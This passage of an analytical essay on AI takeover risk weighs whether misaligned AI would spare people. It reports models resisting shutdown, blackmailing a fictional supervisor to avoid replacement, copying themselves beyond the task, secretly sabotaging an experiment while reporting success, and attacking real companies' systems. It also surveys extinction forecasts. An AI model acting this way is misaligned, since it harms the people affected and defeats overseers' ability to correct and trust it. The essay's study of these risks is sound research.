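The argument that people would hinder an AI even slightly is much weaker for some goals. Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or developing new technology would delay the delivery, and once the milk has arrived, Sia has no remaining goal that people could obstruct.

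Even a limited goal can lead a system to act without limit if it tries to be as certain as possible that it has succeeded. For example, a system with the goal of having enough milk in the fridge might keep checking the fridge, buy a spare one and guard them both. To stay harmless, it would also have to stop once it was sure enough that it had succeeded.

Short-term goals help because taking over the world is slow. Suppose a system earns 1 unit a day while it shares the world with people. It could instead spend 100 days taking over, earning nothing, and then earn 2 units a day for ever. Even if success were certain, this would be worthwhile only if

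$$2\gamma^{100} > 1,$$

which requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.993. A system that discounted the future by 1 per cent a day would do better to leave people alone. It could still harm them whenever the harm paid off at once, for example by taking a hospital's electricity to finish a calculation tonight.

A local goal limits what an AI would find useful. An AI that cared only about the tomatoes in one greenhouse would have no reason to acquire a copper mine in Chile, unless the greenhouse needed the copper. It would still conflict with anyone who planned to knock the greenhouse down.

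An AI could become self-sufficient without having large ambitions if Cotra is right that companies will automate chip plants and power stations for profit. A system with only limited, short-term or local goals, such as finishing the day's orders, would have little reason to make itself self-sufficient, but people could still hand it control of everything it depends on.

A firm rule against seizing power, like the refusals Carlsmith wants developers to train, adds to $R$, the other reasons for sparing people, but doesn't change $C$. Tarsney allows that an agent could be averse to seeking power, but points out that someone who knew nothing about its preferences should think an attraction to power equally likely. Developers can know more than that, because they can train for the aversion and test whether the system still obeys the rule when someone gets in its way.

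## How present models treat people who stand in the way

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly put models in situations where a person is about to switch them off, replace them or overrule them. Some models have responded with blackmail or sabotage, though only in invented settings. In 2026, other models broke into the computers of real companies.

The same behaviour can have several causes. The model may have a goal that makes the person an obstacle, or it may be playing a role set up by the test. It may be following a habit from training that doesn't suit the new situation, or it may have misjudged what is happening. The best way to tell these causes apart is to change one detail and run the test again. If the instructions are made clearer, for example, a goal of survival should still affect what the model does, but a misunderstanding should disappear.

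### Copies that nobody asked for

Researchers at Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic told the agents in their replication tests to copy themselves or to spread. Zhang, Yu and colleagues left that instruction out in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025). They argue that being able to replicate is different from being likely to do so, and their Shanghai laboratory's wider risk reports of July 2025 and February 2026 make the same argument.

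Researchers placed agents on a cluster, a group of computers that can start extra copies of any service running on it. They tested 21 models in two situations, ten times each. In one, the agent was itself a service receiving too many requests, and it was told to bring the load back to a healthy level. The obvious solution was to start more copies of the service, and so of the agent. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies over its ten trials and never made more than the task required, while Qwen2.5-72B made 66 and exceeded the requirement every time.

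Zhang and colleagues count surplus copies as uncontrolled replication, and report that over half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards it. "Uncontrolled replication" is a strong term for starting six or seven servers when two would be enough, because a nervous human engineer might do the same.

In the other situation, an automated process was shutting down copies of the service, and the agent's "primary mission" was to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 now made too many copies in nine trials out of ten. Zhang and colleagues attribute such changes to survival pressure, but an agent with no interest in its own survival would have had the same reason to make a separate copy, because its instructions were to counteract the shutdowns and the scoring counted a separate copy, safe from them, as completing the task. Qwen2.5-72B went from making too many copies every time to never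 doing so, which is odd if threats trigger a drive to survive.

A variation on the overload task tests for such a drive more directly. Zhang and colleagues forbade the agent to use the cluster's resources, and in some trials also warned that failure would lead to its shutdown and replacement. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials with the rule alone and in three of ten with the added threat. The difference is only one trial, though the researchers call it a concerning tendency to ignore constraints when self-preservation is at stake. Their results also show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the rule but Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten trials under each condition, although they write that the Claude models complied perfectly.

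The study is therefore better evidence of poor judgement than of a goal. Copying was a normal way to do the agents' job, and many of them copied too much or ignored a rule that made the job nearly impossible. The closed models also copied only their harness, which isn't self-replication in the strict sense.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known test of how models treat an obstructive person is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). A model could learn from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown (Thorstad, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026). Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in up to 96 per cent of runs, and leading models from other companies also used blackmail.

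Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that Claude Opus 4 also turned to blackmail and corporate espionage without a threat of replacement, when its assigned goal clashed with the company's strategy. It did so after acknowledging that its actions were unethical.

A blackmailer needs the victim, because a threat works only on someone whose decision matters. The models that used blackmail relied on the supervisor to call off the shutdown, but they gave the supervisor's interests very little weight.

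An inbox containing both a shutdown plan and a secret affair reads like the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on human writing has learned how thrillers continue. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", meaning policymakers. The researchers therefore chose the scenario for its drama rather than its likelihood, though that doesn't make the results false.

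However, role-play for the testers' benefit can't fully explain the blackmail. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5 per cent of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic believes the original cause of the blackmail was internet text "portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". If so, the models had learned from people's stories how a threatened AI behaves, and the blackmail was a side effect of training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for such problems during training. After changes to that training, heise reports, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has got full marks on the test.

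A perfect score on a famous test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, so Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, they tested newer models from six developers in more invented scenarios. In one, the model was an agent on a research project at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment because it believed the experiment would remove a model's ability to say it withdrew its consent. The project leader had overruled the agent and restricted what it could post.

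Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it reasoned that open resistance would fail, so it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Most of those ten sometimes interfered openly, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often, in 13 of 20 runs.

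Gemini changed its method when a person blocked the first one, so it was pursuing a goal, but the script had supplied that goal by stating that Gemini had already objected twice. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, although it concealed its interference about as often in those runs (7 of 12) as in the rest (4 of 8). Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one Claude model. The result is good evidence that a current model will deceive people for a goal it picks up from its surroundings, but poor evidence of how often that would happen.

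Obedient models can disregard people too. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failed company hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In another run, it warned the investors without the founder's knowledge after he had told it to stop.

### Working round the off switch

Thorstad describes a less dramatic test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

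The models had instructions to finish the problems but were not told which instruction took priority. When the user told them to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent after the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure.

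| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the problems, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The last row is the most informative because a model with a drive to survive should have resisted hardest when it faced deletion, but Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished its problems. The same clear instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions were a simpler explanation than a survival drive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

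A commenter objected that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this behavior, avoiding shutdown to finish a task, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow version of the idea, in which the model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, but provide no evidence that training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves. The commenter didn't see why the difference mattered, since avoiding shutdown is useful for so many tasks.

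As the researcher says, the experiment shows that the models misjudged which of two instructions took priority, and one more sentence from the user corrected this. But the commenter is right that this is worrying, because a system that had escaped human control would have nobody to add that sentence. In the original version of Palisade's test, which didn't specify which instruction took priority, some of the most capable models nearly always got around the shutdown.

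Thorstad points out that nobody would have been harmed if the models had kept going, so the test can't show that a model would resist shutdown when its actions were leading to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would also interfere with many goals a model might have. His other objection, that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, holds only for the versions of the test with clearer instructions.

### How models rank human and AI lives

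In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models more directly what they preferred. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had them answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options swapped, then looked for a set of scores for the outcomes that would predict the models' choices.

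Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest model's preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes.

To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people in each option and fitted a curve for each group,

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b,$$

where $U$ is the score for saving $N$ people, $a$ measures how much the number matters, and $b$ measures how much the model favours the group. The curves give an exchange rate between groups. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. In a similar test about wellbeing, it ranked its own above that of a middle-class American, and that of other AI systems above that of some people.

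Taken literally, this would be alarming evidence about premise 4, the claim that an AI would not value people for their own sake. But the formula can turn a mild preference into a shocking number. If two groups have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is

$$e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}.$$

If the gap between $b_1$ and $b_2$ is 2.3, the exchange rate is about 3 when $a$ is 2, 10 when $a$ is 1, and 100 when $a$ is 0.5. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will therefore seem to value one group far less, even if it only slightly prefers the other.

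The wording also matters. The model was asked which state of the world it would prefer, without being told that choosing one group meant letting the other die. It also had no way to answer that the options were equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the effect of allowing that answer. GPT-4o again ranked lives by nationality on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but consistently valued them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

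These rankings look more like a side effect of training that appears when a question forces a choice. They don't show that GPT-4o aims to put some lives, or its own wellbeing, above others. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the training data shapes the rankings, because different companies' models grow more alike as they get larger. Two of their other findings are more relevant to people who stand in the way. Larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by physical force, which is reassuring, but also more opposed to having their values changed. Both findings concern the models' stated preferences, but the Gemini results show how much a model's actions can depend on one line of instructions.

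The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries but doesn't compare human lives with AI systems, so GPT-4o's most disturbing answer still hasn't been tested in newer models.

### Break-ins at real companies

Real incidents are better evidence than invented scenarios because nobody designs them to provoke a failure. In one that Lynch and colleagues mention, a volunteer who maintains widely used free software rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

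In September 2026, Anthropic published a much more detailed investigation of four incidents during security tests. Each test asked a Claude model to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly, so the models could reach the real internet.

| Model | What it did | What it took its target to be | How it ended |
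|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | Part of a simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | A practice target for other competitors | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access |
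| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It ran out of its token allowance |

Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later decided that this explanation took the models' written reasoning too much at face value. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1 per cent of its steps.

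The researchers also replayed parts of the incident after editing the model's input. When they added stronger signs that the target was real just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its actions hardly changed. It abandoned its original route to publishing the software only when told outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

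When a researcher interrupted to ask how likely it was that the target was real, Mythos 5 in one case answered 5 per cent. Suppose that solving the exercise is worth 1 and that the harm to a real company would be $H$. Going ahead at a 5 per cent risk makes sense only if

$$0.05H < 1,$$

so the harm must count for less than 20 solved exercises. That is a very low price for breaking into a company. The researcher asked why it was continuing, and Mythos 5 replied that its next step was harmless and cut its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent. Across many such exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

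Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and no attempts to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. In replays, the internal research model always gave up soon after losing its target if the instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, which a system seeking power would be unlikely to do, but the command for doing so didn't work.

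The models disregarded the people whose systems they attacked, or came close to it, without judging that people are unnecessary. They ran on chips and electricity that people supplied, and the companies they attacked were between them and the answer they were looking for. A driver who reverses out of a garage without looking also disregards pedestrians without having an opinion about whether they are useful. A system can therefore disregard people even if premises 1 to 3, on independence and trade, are all false.

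The models still gave some weight to the people they might harm, but less as they went on with the task. An unmistakable warning usually stopped them. In replays, Opus 4.7 stopped attacking the company altogether after a note saying that access was prohibited. A reminder to Mythos 5 about which systems it could touch stopped it 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier.

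Training may explain part of this. Models practise in many simulated environments, so they are usually right to conclude that a situation isn't real, and Anthropic thinks they may have become too quick to do so. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks that taught it to accept failure and respect limits. It released a version without that training, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers this a mistake. The incidents therefore look like poor judgement that training made worse.

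Newer models behave better, though still not well. In a simulated version of the test, Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the older Mythos 5. The automated tester was trying to provoke the models, and the two newer ones did harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

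### Why the risk has been low so far

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

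Huang and colleagues used a similar idea to score 13 models, none of them among the newest. They measured each model's misaligned motives (including self-preservation and a bias towards AI interests), its capability to do harm, and its ability to escape monitoring, then multiplied the three results. For example, a model that scored 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 would get 0.015 overall. If only its capability rose, from 0.1 to 0.8, its overall score would rise eightfold to 0.12.

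The scores correlated strongly (0.84, where 1 is a perfect match) with how often the models caused harm undetected in simulations. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers designed the simulations around the traits they had scored. Still, GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although the two were about equally capable, so capability alone doesn't decide the outcome.

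If METR is right, the risk in 2026 is low mainly because AI systems' capabilities are limited. A system that could copy itself, earn its own money and run its own power stations would no longer have those limits, so the low risk in 2026 gives little reassurance about it.

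## Whether a system that needs nobody would spare people

Premise 6 is that the system has no reason to spare people that outweighs what it would lose by leaving them alone. The worst case for people is a misaligned system that runs its own industry, has already taken control and gains nothing by trading with them. Such a system would lose almost nothing by killing everyone, but it might also gain almost nothing, so even a slight reason to spare people could be enough for it to do so.

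### Killing people by accident or as a precaution

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would destroy humanity, possibly without targeting anyone. If it wanted as much energy as possible, it could build a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, and Earth would freeze in the dark. It could also burn Earth's living things as fuel. People sometimes object that the Sun holds far more energy than all the forests on Earth, but Soares replies that the AI could use both, and would take the forests too if they yielded more energy than it spent collecting them.

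Waste heat from an automated economy might kill people before darkness did. Humanity uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, while Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times as much. If an automated economy doubled its energy use every year, about the pace Binder calculated for its output, its waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight within about 13 years. Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the average surface temperature would climb from about 15 °C to more than 60 °C.

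Soares also thinks the AI would kill people in case they built rivals, because he expects killing them to be easier than watching them closely enough. A commenter replied that the AI could assign several artificial guards to every person, which would use little energy compared with the people's own bodies. That is a good answer if the AI is firmly in control, but a weaker one if it is still fighting for control, because it would not yet have the guards.

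### What it would cost to leave people alone

Paul Christiano answered Soares in the same discussion and asked for numbers. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it. The main drawback of sparing them would be that keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion into space, and he guessed the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

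A system that delays loses resources because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. But this happens over billions of years, and a month is only about a hundred-billionth of ten billion years.

The cost of leaving Earth its sunlight is easier to calculate. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area $\pi r^2$, where $r$ is its radius. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance, $d$, it has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi d^2$. With both lengths in metres, Earth's share is

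$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.4 \times 10^6)^2}{4 \times (1.5 \times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}.$$

An AI that collected all the Sun's other light would therefore give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion to keep Earth lit.

Living things are worth even less as fuel. Soares estimated, from memory, that burning those on a square metre would release about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that were true everywhere, burning every living thing on Earth would yield as much energy as the planet gets from ten days of sunlight, an amount the Sun gives off in 0.0004 seconds.

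### A small cost still needs a reason

In his essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky used the same figure to make the opposite point. He applied the fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, and got $77.18. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can easily afford it. If he did send it, his wanting to would explain the gift far better than his wealth would.

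This argument refutes the view that the size of the Solar System is enough to protect Earth, but not Christiano's view. He agrees that the AI would need a reason to spare people but thinks a very weak one would do. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on treating fictional characters well.

Whether a weak reason is enough depends on how the AI weighs it. Suppose it controls $R$ galaxies and sparing people costs a fraction $c$ of them. One kind of AI values humanity as much as some fixed number of galaxies, $h$, and spares people only if

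$$h > cR.$$

Another kind will spend a fixed share, $w$, of whatever it has on things it cares about slightly, and spares people if

$$w > c.$$

Getting richer makes no difference for the second AI, but for the first it can be fatal to people. About 4 billion galaxies are within reach, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's long-term prospects, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. To spare people, the first AI would have to value humanity more than those four galaxies.

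A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, used fruit to illustrate why valuing something slightly doesn't guarantee it a small share of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples.

Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's copy of the post, imagined an AI that counts each human death as −1 and each star it can use as +1,000. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone. But with those values it would let everyone die, even though it cares about each person, because eight billion deaths count only as much as 8 million stars. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, a delay that put four galaxies out of reach would lose 400 billion stars, 50,000 times more than the AI would give up to save everyone.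 If the delay lost only a trillionth of all resources, that would still be 50 times too much.

Greenblatt replied to the fruit argument that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a small share of resources, and that most people wouldn't kill the inhabitants of another planet to gain a galaxy. A critic thought this was a human quirk that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. The critic may be right about a system that only adds up outcomes. But people who refuse may be following a rule against murder rather than miscalculating, and developers are trying to train similar rules into models.

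### Slight kindness

Christiano doubts that anyone can be confident that an AI would have no concern for the civilisation that built it. Preferences form in messy ways, and a mind with many preferences has many chances to include a kind one. He also notes that evolution did not select people for kindness to weaker species, yet he thinks people would devote well over a millionth of their resources to them. Training at least rewards models for helping people.

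Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good goals altogether. Christiano's argument is also limited because humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, and one example is a poor basis for a prediction about machines. But he only needs to show that kindness isn't extremely unlikely, and the one example we have is some evidence for that.

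A slightly kind AI might still not do what people want. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with a faint preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

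Such a system might also keep people but change them to suit itself. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even keen conservationists might edit out parasites that torture their hosts if they could. Similarly, people are very fond of dogs but have bred some that can hardly breathe.

Christiano answers that someone who tries to help another creature, and sees that it hates the help, normally tries something else. An AI that could talk to people could ask them what they want. This is a good answer to the problem of careless wishes, since current models already do a fair job of working out what people mean. It is weaker against the case of an AI that edits humans, because that AI would fully understand the objection and still think it knew better, as parents do when a toddler refuses a bath. Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people and change them, rather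 than kill them.

The Claude models' break-ins at real companies are weak evidence for both sides. Ordinary training had given the models some concern for the people they might harm, but that concern rarely stopped them unless there was an unmistakable warning.

### Two forecasts

Greenblatt used these considerations to estimate rough probabilities, though he called his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Assuming that misaligned AIs had already seized effectively all power, he expected about half of all living people to die and put the chance of extinction at 25 per cent.

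The largest danger in the forecast is industrial expansion, with a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone. Greenblatt thought it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. But he saw a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would fail, because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or just never got round to it. The chance that a slight motive exists and works is therefore

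$$0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68.$$

A strong motive, which he thought 30 per cent likely, would improve the odds a little. Killing during the takeover itself added a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An active wish to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounted to killing them, added another 4 per cent. If people avoided extinction, he still expected about 35 per cent of them to die. The total is

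$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51.$$

Greenblatt became less optimistic in later comments. He put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 per cent. He gave only a 35 per cent chance that the AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. By his own rough guess, about 60 per cent of his hope came from the possibility that somebody far away might give the AIs something in return for doing so.

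John Clark Levin published a more sharply divided forecast in 2026. He gave a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone or leave a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, and a 63 per cent chance that it would kill fewer than 1 per cent of people. He gave the remaining 8 per cent to everything in between. If AIs did take over, he expected about 89 per cent of people to die.

Levin doubts that billions of people would quietly die as a side effect. He expects that if the oceans began to heat up, people would fight, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He also thinks defences tend to fail suddenly, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals and the death rate jumps. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, roughly half kill everyone on board, and few kill about half the passengers.

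People would surely resist, but the comparison with aircraft is weak. The Black Death killed somewhere between a third and a half of Europe's population, which is just the kind of result Levin considers unlikely. His 89 per cent also leaves almost no room for a takeover that spares nearly everyone. The first and middle outcomes add up to 37 per cent, and if half of humanity dies on average in the middle one, the expected share of deaths is

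$$\frac{0.29 + 0.08 \times 0.5}{0.37} \approx 0.89.$$

So the figure works only if nearly every takeover is one of the deadly outcomes. Greenblatt and Christiano would dispute exactly that.

### Distant watchers and buyers

An AI that had defeated everyone on Earth might still have to consider civilisations elsewhere. Soares finds it plausible that it would store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens it met later. Christiano suggests that a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI could run simulations in which other AIs wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that had apparently conquered Earth couldn't be certain it wasn't in such a simulation.

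Let $p$ be the chance that the AI is facing such a test, and $B$ the reward for passing, as a share of everything it hopes to control. Caution favours sparing people if

$$pB > c.$$

If the chance is one in a million and the reward is a thousandth, $pB$ is a billionth, which is just enough to offset Christiano's highest estimate of what the system would give up by sparing people.

Pascal's wager says people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, but a different god might reward disbelief. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader raises the same difficulty about distant buyers. Some might pay for living, free people, but others might prefer a perfect frozen specimen. A stored copy would suit more of them, since the AI could rebuild the people later if a buyer asked. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that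 people would consider as bad as death.

Suspecting that it is in a simulation can make an AI more careful or more reckless. Claude Mythos 5 was more reckless because it treated real companies as part of an exercise. An AI that thought its victims were imaginary would behave well only if it also thought someone was evaluating its behavior.

### Curiosity about people

When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He expected such a system to favour humanity because people are interesting, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

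In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander argued that an AI's curiosity about humans would not guarantee their safety. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest, as scientists have occasionally kept colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they knew. The AI would not need to keep everyone to satisfy its curiosity either, since a polling company can learn a good deal about a country from a thousand people.

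Alexander also doubted that developers could train the right sort of curiosity. An AI rewarded for exploring might come to want to know the position of every atom in the Solar System, which would be much easier if the Solar System were empty.

Musk gave a better version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that eliminating humanity would gain an AI only a few more robots, much like the ones it already had, and that it would lose the chance to see how humanity developed. This is Christiano's argument that sparing people would take few resources, with curiosity instead of kindness as the motive. It partly answers the worry about boredom, because even a very faint interest in people might be enough reason to give up so little.

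Patel objected that people are less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks, but an AI with a planet's worth of matter has choices besides people and rocks. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, and add that an AI with an interest in history might be content with a digital record. They also doubt that an AI would need anything like human curiosity to investigate the world. People feel some kinship with a raccoon that fiddles with a sealed container, but *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another of their supplements, explains that this fondness takes extra mental machinery, and an AI could be very good at science without it.

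### Living things as a cooling system

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that living things help keep Earth habitable, predicted in *Novacene* (2019) that electronic beings would come to think thousands of times faster than people. He expected them to live peacefully alongside other life because they too would need a cool planet. Plants and algae take carbon dioxide out of the air, which weakens the greenhouse effect, so machines that depended on this cooling would have good reason to protect them.

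Even if Lovelock was right about the cooling, his argument gives a machine more reason to spare forests and plankton than to spare people. People have been warming the planet, so a machine that followed his reasoning might keep the plankton and regard humanity as part of the problem.

The machines might not need the algae for long. The Sun brightens by only about 1 per cent every hundred million years, and shades in space could cancel that out by blocking 1 per cent of its light. An AI that could build a Dyson sphere could certainly build those shades. Waste heat would be a far more urgent problem for a fast-growing machine economy. Forests couldn't remove it, but the machines could solve the problem by moving their factories off the planet. Lovelock's argument therefore works best for machines that are stuck on Earth and growing slowly.

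### Survival without a say

Sparing people could mean several things, and some would take far fewer resources than others. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Ruining the planet and keeping people in shelters would take less. Keeping people only as *uploads*, digital copies of their brains, would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts, or roughly two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. An AI that cared just enough to keep people might still let the oceans be destroyed.

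Many people would regard an upload as a copy of someone who had died. Greenblatt counts uploading people without their consent as killing them, unless they would accept it on reflection.

The survivors might still live very well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that factory-farmed animals suffer because people get something out of them. A fully self-sufficient AI would get nothing out of people, so it would have no reason to work them hard or pen them in, as it might if they were slightly useful.

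But comfort would not give people any control. Musk told Patel that he didn't expect humans to be in charge of something vastly more intelligent than they were. In the essay on disempowerment, people keep a tiny sliver of the reachable universe while the AIs take the rest. People can't catch up through effort or learning, because they never get the matter and energy they would need. A commenter on the essay called this a very fragile equilibrium, because people would die out if the AIs valued them slightly less and would get a share of power if the AIs valued them slightly more.

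The arrangement would also have to last. People without power could not enforce a promise, so their survival would depend on every generation of AIs wanting them alive. The essay assumes that the AIs can keep their descendants' values from drifting. If they couldn't, a later generation might decide that it wanted Earth's sunlight.

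## Whether copying and selection would change the goals

A system's regard for people could fade over the generations, either because copies that lack it make more copies of themselves or because each copy changes as it learns. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that people who worry about AI have neglected selection. Selection is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and it works on software as well as on animals. Instrumental convergence, by contrast, depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

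### Three conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions:

- variation, meaning that the members of a population differ;
- inheritance, meaning that later members resemble the ones they came from;
- differences in reproduction, meaning that some kinds leave more successors than others.

None of these conditions requires DNA. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, because companies will adapt agents to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and imitate whatever succeeds. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it.

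Hendrycks argues that selection would probably make AIs selfish, meaning that they would behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense, whether or not they intended to. By that definition, an AI that takes over somebody's job is often selfish. This kind of selfishness is very different from disregard for human life, which selection would produce only if AIs that cared about people were copied less.

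Selection can also favour kindness, as Marshall hoped it would in machines. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, who may return the favour, but Hendrycks points out that people would have little to offer a far more capable AI in return. Animals also help their relatives. Biologists' usual rule is that a gene for helping spreads if

$$rb > c,$$

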